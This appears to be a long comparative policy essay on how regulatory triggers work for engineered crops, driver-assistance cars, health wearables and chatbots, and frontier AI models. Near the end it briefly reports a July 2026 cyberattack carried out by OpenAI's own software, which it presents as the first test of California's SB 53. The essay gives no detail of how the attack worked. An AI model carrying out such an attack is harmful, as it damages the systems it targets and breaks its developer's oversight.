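In principle the United States chose product-based regulation. Its 1986 biotechnology policy divided regulation among existing agencies and called for them to judge products by their characteristics and risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). But the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), had to work from old laws against plant pests (insects, bacteria and other organisms that damage plants).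 Its 1987 rules covered only genetically engineered plants, and only if the engineering involved a plant pest or APHIS had reason to believe the resulting plant was one.

Early genetic engineers nearly always used plant pests. Many carried new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumors on plants by inserting its own DNA. They also used genetic switches from a plant virus. The definition therefore let APHIS review almost every engineered crop, even though nobody thought a trace of *Agrobacterium* DNA was the main danger.

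The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro made a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass without any of this. The company used a gene gun to shoot DNA from corn, rice and thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, into the bluegrass (Voosen, *In major shift, USDA clears way for GM bluegrass*, 2011). Glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need. The thale cress gene produced a form of that enzyme that kept the grass alive (ISAAA, *Kentucky Bluegrass*, 2011).

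In September 2010, Scotts wrote to APHIS arguing that its grass met none of the criteria in the rules. APHIS agreed on July 1, 2011. Because Scotts had used no plant pest, the agency had "no reason to believe it is a plant pest", as quoted by the campaign group Beyond Pesticides. Scotts could then run field trials without permits and sell the grass without approval.

APHIS might also have used its power under the Plant Protection Act of 2000 to restrict noxious weeds. Two advocacy groups had asked it to do so, but it declined for both engineered and ordinary bluegrass, as Farm and Dairy's *USDA responds to regulation requests regarding Kentucky bluegrass* reported. The other two agencies in the 1986 policy had no obvious role either. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews plants that produce pesticides, whereas this lawn grass only survives one. The Food and Drug Administration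 deals with food, which the grass is not.

Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that a plant with no potential to become a plant pest "can escape regulation entirely" (The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*). Her organization later pointed out that kudzu, a vine that smothers trees across the American South, was not on the federal list of noxious weeds. It also objected that Scotts employees were about to plant the new grass at their homes, whereas companies had previously grown unapproved engineered crops only in monitored plots (Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through*).

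The critics had a precedent in another grass, a creeping bentgrass that Scotts and Monsanto had developed for golf courses. It also tolerated glyphosate, but it used a gene from *Agrobacterium*, which brought it under APHIS's rules, so Scotts needed permits to test it. The bentgrass escaped from test plots in Oregon anyway and established itself in the wild. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty over its handling of the trials.

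In January 2017 APHIS nevertheless released the bentgrass from regulation. The companies had argued in their petition that the grass was unlikely to be a plant pest (Genetic Literacy Project, *USDA will not regulate Scotts' and Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant GMO grass*, 2017). Once APHIS concludes that a plant is not a pest, its plant-pest rules give it no authority to keep regulating the plant, even if it is hard to kill. The trigger therefore mattered during testing, when APHIS could set conditions and penalize Scotts for breaking them, but it had little effect on whether either grass could eventually be sold.

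Scotts used the bluegrass method again, notifying APHIS of a second bluegrass and a St. Augustinegrass in January 2012 and a tall fescue in April 2013. Each time it cited the 2011 decision. Sod growers later sold a St. Augustinegrass of this kind under the name ProVista. The gene gun was already a common laboratory tool, so using one was not in itself evidence of evasion. But replacing microbial DNA with plant DNA, like the switch to synthetic nicotine, took the product outside a definition without reducing the risk that worried people.

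Gene editing made such cases routine, because an edited plant may contain no DNA from any other species. A Pennsylvania State University scientist made a white button mushroom brown more slowly by deleting a few base pairs of its DNA, without adding any. In 2016 APHIS told him that it would not regulate the mushroom.

### The 2020 rule and the court

In May 2020 APHIS replaced its 1987 system, under which the use of a plant pest decided whether an engineered plant needed review. The new rule based that decision on the combination of the plant, its trait and the way the trait worked. If APHIS had already cleared a combination, developers could use it again without a new review. A new herbicide-tolerant grass made by Scotts's method would generally have needed at least an initial review under this rule.

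The rule also exempted plants with certain changes that APHIS thought a conventional breeder could have produced. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified, or ask APHIS for written confirmation. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would now escape any oversight. By late 2024 APHIS had exempted at least 99 plants, according to Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*.

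The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued in 2021. On December 2, 2024, James Donato, a federal judge in California, struck down the rule as arbitrary. He found that APHIS had said for more than a decade that it should bring its noxious-weed power into these regulations, then left it out without addressing its own earlier concerns. He also found that the agency had ignored scientific evidence against its premise that the exempted changes were no different from those of ordinary breeding.

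Donato rejected the broader claim that the act required APHIS to use its noxious-weed power here. He read it as leaving that choice to the agency, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*. APHIS could therefore adopt much the same rule again if it gave better reasons.

The ruling brought back the old regulations, but only for the future. Exemptions that APHIS had already confirmed remain valid. A company with a confirmation letter from November 2024 can keep growing its edited crop freely, while a competitor who developed a similar crop two months later has to start again under the 1987 definition. The groups that sued wanted more oversight, and for some plants they got it, but their lawsuit also restored the definition that had left the bluegrass unregulated. That gap had lasted about ten years, from the 2011 decision until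 the 2020 rule took full effect in October 2021, and it has been open again since the ruling three years later.

The old regulations still apply. A developer whose plant falls under them must file a petition for every new "transformation event" (a separate insertion of DNA), even if it puts the same gene into the same crop. On November 9, 2026, APHIS announced that it had received another such petition, for engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

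In June 2026, USDA sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt plants it has already reviewed and plants that the EPA regulates, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). A month earlier, in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA had asked whether its plant-pest rules should distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones at all. The department said that decades of reviews had not revealed a distinct set of risks. Dropping the distinction would make the trigger product-based, but the product would still have to be a plant pest. A plant that was only a stubborn weed would remain outside the rules unless APHIS also used its noxious-weed power.

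### Gene editing in the European Union

The EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) regulates organisms based on the process used to make them. Anyone who wants to grow or sell a GMO must first get authorization, which requires a risk assessment. The law exempts plants made by older kinds of mutagenesis, such as radiation, because people had grown them safely for decades. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover mutagenesis techniques that appeared or mostly developed after 2001. A breeder therefore needs GMO authorization to grow or sell a plant with a single edited letter of DNA, but not one with thousands of unknown mutations caused by radiation.

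The Court had a reason for caution, since only the older methods had a long safety record. But the ruling was hard to enforce. Suppose an inspector tests imported wheat and finds that one letter of its DNA differs from the usual sequence. The shipment is illegal without authorization if the change came from editing, but legal if it arose naturally or from radiation. The DNA is identical in each case, and the EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can tell such plants apart. The inspector would need the breeder's records, perhaps from a country that does not regulate edited wheat differently from other wheat.

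The EU adopted a law on gene-edited crops, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on July 16 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, and edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The law covers gene editing and the insertion of genes from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop. It divides the resulting plants into two categories.

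A category 1 plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one and is exempt from GMO law, although its seed must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. An edited plant qualifies if it meets these limits:

- Each substitution or insertion is no longer than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Deletions can be any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three of these changes.
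- The plant has no more than 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat, with six sets, may therefore have three times as many as barley, which has two.

All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need authorization, under somewhat more flexible rules. Transgenic plants stay under the old law.

Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* (2026) describes the reform as a move to regulating edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. Genetic make-up does decide which of the law's two categories a plant falls into, but the breeder's technique decides whether the law applies at all, so the EU has combined a process trigger with a product test. The test's numerical limits make it predictable, but they measure how much DNA changed rather than how dangerous the change is, and deleting one gene could matter more than making 20 harmless substitutions.

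A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide is excluded from category 1, however small the edit. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament asked for these exclusions. According to the law's preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". If so, the same exclusion should cover a herbicide-tolerant crop bred with radiation, but it does not. Inspectors also still face the problem that a small edit for herbicide tolerance can look exactly like a natural mutation.

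The exclusions apply to traits "intended to be conveyed" by the edit, which makes them an intended-use trigger. A developer might describe a plant as disease-resistant and treat its herbicide tolerance as a side effect. To guard against this, the law requires scientific evidence linking each modification to the claimed trait, and enforcement will depend largely on that evidence.

The reform does not cover fungi or animals, so the slow-browning mushroom would still be a GMO in Europe. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's remaining limits. The EU courts could still annul the reform. Slovakia and a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association have asked them to do so, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new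 GMO rules* by GMWatch, a campaign site that opposes genetically engineered crops.

### Canada's novel traits

Canada has used a product trigger since the 1990s, so the breeder's method does not affect whether a plant needs review. Anyone who wants to release a "plant with novel traits" needs authorization from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. A trait is novel if it is new to that crop in Canada and could harm the environment, for instance by making the plant a weed or by spreading to wild relatives. Health Canada separately reviews novel foods.

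Canada requires authorization for some conventionally bred crops. In the 1990s, breeders used chemical mutagenesis to produce canola that tolerates imidazolinone herbicides, and Canadian regulators reviewed it before farmers could grow it. In the United States, APHIS's biotechnology rules did not apply because the plant was not genetically engineered. The EU exempted the method from its rules on genetically modified organisms.

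Canada can regulate a crop without knowing how its mutations arose, which was an advantage with a later canola from the American company Cibus. Canada authorized the canola in 2013 after reviewing its tolerance to herbicides. In 2020 Greenpeace and other groups announced a test for the plant, which they called an illegal gene-edited crop in Europe. The test could detect the mutation but not show how it had arisen, and the plant's legal status in Europe depended on that origin. Cibus said the mutation had appeared by chance in cells grown in the laboratory.

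The rules for four kinds of plant compare as follows:

| Plant | Covered by APHIS's rules now? | Needs EU GMO authorization from July 2028? | Needs review in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant crop with a gene from *Agrobacterium* | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the trait is novel |
| Herbicide-tolerant grass with genes only from unrelated plants | No | Yes | Yes, if the trait is novel |
| Crop with a small edit for herbicide tolerance | Only if a plant pest is involved | Yes | Yes, if the trait is novel |
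| Crop with the same mutation, caused by radiation | No | No | Yes, if the trait is novel |

Conventional breeders in Canada face regulatory costs that their American competitors can avoid. A breeder whose plant has a novel trait must pay for laboratory work and field studies comparing it with ordinary varieties, then wait for the review to finish before selling seed. These requirements are hardest on public breeding programs and on crops such as flax and lentils, whose seed sales are too small to cover much regulatory expense.

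Breeders have also complained that they cannot tell in advance what is novel. Tolerance to a new herbicide is easy to classify, but drought tolerance is harder because every breeding program tries to improve it a little, and no obvious point separates a better variety from a new trait. A cautious breeder may drop an unusual plant early to avoid the question. The EU's limit of 20 nucleotides avoids this uncertainty, but it is only loosely connected with risk.

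In May 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency issued new guidance confirming that gene-edited plants face the same test as conventionally bred ones and explaining which environmental effects would require a review. Developers normally decide for themselves whether a plant could have those effects. Organic farmers objected that they might not learn which seeds were edited, since a plant without a novel trait does not have to appear on any government list.

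### Time, approvals and trade

USDA reported that certain reviews under the 2020 rule took about 41 days on average, and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants. By comparison, Scotts waited about ten months for a letter saying that its bluegrass needed no review. Scotts and Monsanto first petitioned for the bentgrass in the early 2000s and got an answer in 2017. The 2020 rule appears to have saved time, but these figures do not measure how much, because developers with simple edits had the most reason to use the new process, while the bentgrass was a difficult case that had escaped during testing.

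European farmers have grown almost no engineered crops, whereas most American corn and soybeans are engineered. Europe's process trigger does not explain this difference, since APHIS also regulated those American crops because of how companies had made them. The approval rules differed more. APHIS has to release a plant from regulation once it finds no pest risk, while EU authorization involves a vote by national governments, which may also ban cultivation on their own territory. Consumers also mattered, and even opponents of the new EU law attribute the near absence of these crops to resistance from shoppers and the market (GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*).

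Trade also prevents countries from regulating engineered crops in isolation. When APHIS issued its 2020 rule, an American grain and feed association warned that exempting plants without enough public information could disrupt exports. An engineered variety had already disrupted Canadian flax exports. Canada authorized the variety, called Triffid, in the 1990s, but growers feared losing European buyers and had it withdrawn from sale in 2001. In 2009 inspectors found traces of it in shipments to Europe, where it had never been authorized, and Canadian farmers temporarily lost their largest flax market.

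## Driver-assistance systems and health chatbots

The legal status of driving and medical software depends much more on how the seller describes the product than a crop's does. A regulator can test a crop for herbicide tolerance without asking the breeder what the crop is for. But a company that says its car only assists the driver, or that its app only promotes wellness, may need no advance approval, even if customers let the car drive itself or rely on the app for medical advice.

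### Uber's monitored cars

California passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and since 2014 rules under that law have required a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test one on public roads. *Section 38750* of the California Vehicle Code (2019) defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The definition excludes driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic emergency braking.

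On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco without a permit, using self-driving Volvos with an Uber employee ready to take over. California's DMV told it to stop the same day, in a letter reprinted in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016). Anthony Levandowski, Uber's head of self-driving technology, refused. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he argued that the cars were not autonomous because they could not drive without monitoring. He said they worked the same way as Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of Californians used without a permit.

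Uber's reading fitted the words of the statute but was hard to square with the permit system. The DMV's testing rules at the time required a trained driver in every test car. If a watching driver took a car outside the definition, hardly any test would have needed a permit, yet 20 companies had obtained permits covering 130 cars. The comparison with Autopilot was harder to answer, because both systems needed a human to watch them. The main difference was that Uber was trying to build a car that would eventually need nobody, but the statute referred to a car's capabilities and didn't mention its developer's goals.

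The DMV said it could issue the permit in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). But a permit holder had to train its drivers, show that it could pay for accidents, and report collisions and any time a driver had to switch the technology off for safety. Other companies had accepted these duties, and the DMV published the reports.

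The state never asked a judge to interpret the definition. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them improperly because they did not mark the cars as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The next day Uber put the cars on trucks to Arizona. Arizona required no special permit, and its governor had been promoting the state as an alternative (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

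Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee in the driver's seat had been watching a television program on a phone. California also relied on human drivers to supervise test cars, so its permit requirement might not have prevented the crash, but the crash undermined Levandowski's claim that a monitored Uber was "no different than any other car on the road".

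### Automation levels

Regulators now classify driving systems by a scale from the engineering society SAE International. Level 0 means no sustained automation. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the other levels in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

- **Level 1:** the system helps with steering or with speed, but not both at once.
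- **Level 2:** it can control both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged.
- **Level 3:** it does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** it does all the driving in some conditions and needs no one ready to take over.
- **Level 5:** it can drive anywhere, in any conditions.

California's statute now uses SAE Levels 3 to 5 to define "autonomous vehicle". The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 depends on who is responsible for watching the road, which a bystander cannot see. Two cars might steer through the same junction equally well, but one is Level 2 because its maker tells the driver to keep watching, and the other is Level 4. The SAE standard assigns levels by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a statute that relies on them has an intended-use trigger.

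### "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla told regulators and customers different things about the same software. In late 2020, while the company was charging $10,000 for "Full Self-Driving", its lawyers wrote to the California DMV that the test version could not recognize or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, and that the system would remain at Level 2 even after full release, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile predicting fully autonomous cars within the year. When DMV officials asked a Tesla software director about this, they recorded the answer as "Elon’s tweet does not match engineering reality", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

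The DMV accepted the lower classification after watching demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley. Tesla's customers could therefore try out the software on public roads without Tesla having to report their miles or interventions to the state. Tesla documented 562 miles of autonomous testing in California from 2016 to 2025, and none after 2019, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides in 2023.

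In July 2025 Tesla started a "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters explains that human drivers used Full Self-Driving as an assistance feature, so legally it was a chauffeur service. Most firms that relabel a product give it a modest name to avoid a rule, but Tesla used the modest description only with regulators and marketed the service as a robotaxi.

Tesla may still have classified the software correctly, since its drivers did have to watch the road and the limitations described in its letters were real. The state's rule also had a weakness. It required reports from a company that used trained employees to supervise unfinished software, but required little from one whose customers did the supervising.

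State rules that took effect in April 2026 address Uber's argument. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5, and a person monitoring a test car does not change its status. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant evidence, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. A company's letter calling its product Level 2 is therefore no longer enough if the DMV finds better evidence of what the company is building. But the statute still refers to technology that "has the capability" to drive itself, so a company could argue that the DMV exceeded the statute by including design goals in its definition.

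The new rules also ended the requirement to report every time a driver switched off the system. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that those reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Some of the information that Level 2 companies had avoided giving was therefore evidently of little use for judging safety. Permit holders now report takeovers caused by a failure that stops the system from driving reliably.

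### Federal powers over Level 2

Federal law lets NHTSA order a recall of any vehicle or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and driver-assistance software counts as equipment, so the agency did not need to decide whether a Tesla was autonomous. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings for drivers who used Autopilot. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving after reports that some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) counts 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

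NHTSA can open a defect investigation without a crash, but crash reports help it decide where to look. Since 2021 it has ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving either kind of system. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report if the software switched itself off just before impact. The order also counts a prototype as automated if the developer intends the finished version to be, so Uber's 2016 argument would fail here too.

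But the level still affects how much a company must report. NHTSA reduced the duties for Level 2 in June 2025:

| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | No report | Monthly report |

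Before the change, manufacturers of Level 2 systems also had to report crashes that led to a tow. NHTSA said it was removing unnecessary burdens. Consumer Reports replied that regulators needed more data on these systems. The remaining categories cover the worst crashes, but a regulator looking for a defect would also want to know about less serious crashes, which happen more often.

The public sees less than NHTSA does because manufacturers may ask the agency to keep crash descriptions and software versions confidential. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from federal records with parts blacked out. A system may have been on during a crash without causing it, and outsiders would need the missing descriptions to judge whether it did.

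### California's case against the names

Besides issuing test permits, the DMV licenses car manufacturers and dealers, and it can suspend a license for misleading advertising. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to suggest that its cars could drive themselves. Tesla had also said on its website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver’s seat".

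After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge found the marketing unlawful. The judge wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted by Electrek (2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend the dealer license unless Tesla addressed its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

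On February 17, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its manufacturer and dealer licenses. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The outcome came more than two years after the accusation and nearly five years after the advertisements began in May 2021.

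Tesla had stayed out of the permit system by stating that its cars were not autonomous, and that statement helped to show that its advertising was misleading. A company that describes one product in two ways runs the risk that a regulator will compare the descriptions. But the DMV's case only required Tesla to change its wording, not to test the software differently or monitor drivers more closely.

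Buyers have had more trouble challenging Tesla's self-driving claims. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action over them because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. That month Tesla also renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after German objections, but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

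On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and so cannot be described as driver assistance. US manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the day service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. The boundary dispute is now about whether rules written for cars with drivers cover the Cybercab, rather than whether the car drives itself.

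### Intended use and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical products based on their intended use for decades. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. A flat wooden stick is a device when sold to doctors for holding down tongues, but not when sold for making ice pops.

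Some medical devices, such as tongue depressors, can go on sale without FDA review. The maker of a moderate-risk device must usually show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the maker of a high-risk device must normally supply clinical evidence. The FDA does not have to accept what a seller says about a product's intended use, because its regulations let it also consider the product's advertising, design and circumstances of sale.

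The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the device definition. Two matter most here:

- **Wellness:** software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
- **Clinical decision support:** software that gives recommendations to health professionals and lets them review the reasons for themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals from the body.

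The second exclusion does not cover advice to patients. A program that suggests possible diagnoses to doctors may fall outside the FDA's mandate, but the same program is a device if it is sold to patients. The distinction assumes that doctors can catch mistakes that patients would miss.

### The WHOOP letter

WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep and exercise. In 2025 it added a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day, which it described as a wellness tool. In a warning letter on July 14, the FDA told WHOOP that the feature was an unauthorized medical device. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so WHOOP could not change the intended use by adding a disclaimer. WHOOP disagreed and kept offering the feature.

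Both sides had a reasonable argument. Athletes may want to know how sleep and stress affect their blood pressure, just as they look at their heart rate. But a falsely normal reading could persuade someone with dangerously high blood pressure not to see a doctor, despite any disclaimer.

On January 6, 2026, less than six months after the letter, the FDA issued new guidance that moved much closer to WHOOP's position. A noninvasive wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose can now count as a wellness product if the maker offers the numbers only for wellness. The maker must validate any values that look like clinical measurements, and must not present the product as a substitute for an authorized device or as a guide to treatment. It may suggest that a user with unusual readings see a health professional, without naming a disease.

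On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on clinical software. It had previously treated software that gave a doctor only one recommendation as a device, because the exclusion was for tools that offered options. It now said it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions. Congress had not changed the statute. The FDA changed the boundary through interpretation, as the FCC had done with broadband, and a later commissioner could reverse the change.

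### Chatbots that give medical advice

The day after the FDA issued the guidance, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health. It described the new feature as meant to support medical care, not replace it, and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic introduced health-record connections for its Claude chatbot the same week and also advised users to consult professionals.

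These disclaimers matter legally because they state an intended use, and they also give sensible advice. But users who upload blood test results and ask what is wrong are asking for something close to a diagnosis, and the chatbot will often suggest one. In such cases, the seller's stated purpose is a poor guide to what the product does.

Developers have become less consistent about including warnings in the answers themselves. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put the same medical questions to successive language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 models to 0.97 percent for 2025 models. Users can start to ignore constant warnings, so the decline did not necessarily make them less safe, but it left the stated limits mostly in places that a user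 might never read.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman and colleagues gave two general-purpose models the FDA's criteria for excluding clinical software from device regulation and told them to stay within those limits. Both models still readily produced advice that would make a specialized program a device, including in emergencies, where a user has no time to check the reasoning. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better. But a developer whose model answers open-ended questions still cannot list its medical functions in advance, unlike the maker of a blood pressure monitor.

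The intended-use trigger can also put a company that openly builds a medical product at a disadvantage. The consumer app Woebot, a chatbot designed to deliver a form of talk therapy, closed in June 2025. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People could still discuss their depression with a general chatbot whose developer had not sought FDA authorization for that use.

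Other laws cover part of this. The FTC can act if a developer misleads users about how reliable its medical answers are, and it has been studying companion chatbots. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. But the Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy, so a company may again avoid the law by describing its product differently.

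### Counting foreseeable use

One proposed remedy is to treat a use as intended if the developer could easily foresee it. A developer that publishes the number of people who ask its product about their health would have difficulty claiming that it did not foresee this use. Stephen Gilbert and colleagues (2023) stated their position in the title of their article, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*.

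The FDA made a similar argument about tobacco in 1996, when it claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, partly because manufacturers could foresee that smokers would use them to satisfy a nicotine addiction. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 because Congress had dealt with tobacco through other laws, which left the argument about foreseeability unsettled. An appeals court had been stricter in 1980, when it said that consumers must use a product "nearly exclusively" for a medical purpose before a regulator can infer the seller's intent from their use alone. Chatbots would easily fail that test. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that health made up a little over 5 percent of ChatGPT messages.

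The FDA's current regulation is less clear about chatbots. Under wording adopted in 2021, a company's knowledge that health professionals use an authorized device in a new way is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. This protects doctors' freedom to depart from the label. The regulation does not mention patients using a product that the FDA has never reviewed, so the agency could arguably count a chatbot developer's knowledge of such use as evidence of intent, along with features such as a connection to medical records.

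The main objection is that foreseeability has no obvious limit. Every capable chatbot will answer medical questions, so every one would count as a medical device, and perhaps search engines would too. The FDA reviews a device for particular uses, but a chatbot's users may ask about any disease, and its developer may change the model several times a year. If developers responded by blocking medical questions, people who cannot easily see a doctor would lose help that is often good.

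The 2016 act seems to offer a way around this when engineers can separate a product's functions, because it limits FDA regulation to the device functions. A phone with a heart-monitoring app, for example, does not become a medical device as a whole. But a general-purpose model uses the same network to write poems and interpret blood tests, so testing the medical function means testing most of the model.

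A narrower rule could cover only features built for health, such as one that reads a user's medical records. This would be much easier to administer and would cover the products that most encourage people to rely on them. However, a developer could remove the feature and let users paste the same records into the ordinary chat window. The rule would then discourage developers from offering the health feature, which has better privacy and more careful testing.

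Legislators could also apply only some of a regulator's powers to a product, as NHTSA did with Level 2 cars. They could require developers to test answers and report serious injuries whenever medical use is foreseeable, but require advance approval only for products sold as medical. This seems to suit general chatbots better than full device review would. Reporting would be harder than it is for cars, though, because a car can record that its software was on when it crashed, while a chatbot developer seldom learns whether a user took the advice or what happened afterwards.

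## Frontier AI laws and the Hugging Face attack

Regulators cannot learn much about a general-purpose model from its developer's account of what it is for. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore written laws for the most capable models, often called frontier models, that start from the amount of computation used in training. In July 2026, a cyberattack by OpenAI's own software was the first serious test of California's law.

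### California's threshold and Europe's

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer does after the first training run.

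Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about certain safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

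Under SB 53, developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

The revenue test adds an entity-based trigger to the technical one. According to an earlier analysis by the committee, legislators added it, initially with a $100 million threshold, to avoid overburdening startups. But a startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers would have only the lighter duties. It also could not be fined under the act for neglecting those duties, because the act's penalties apply only to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed test, based on research spending, would cover such a company.

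The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The EU threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute used to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable or influential, based on evidence such as test results and the number of business users. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

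California gave no official a similar power. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

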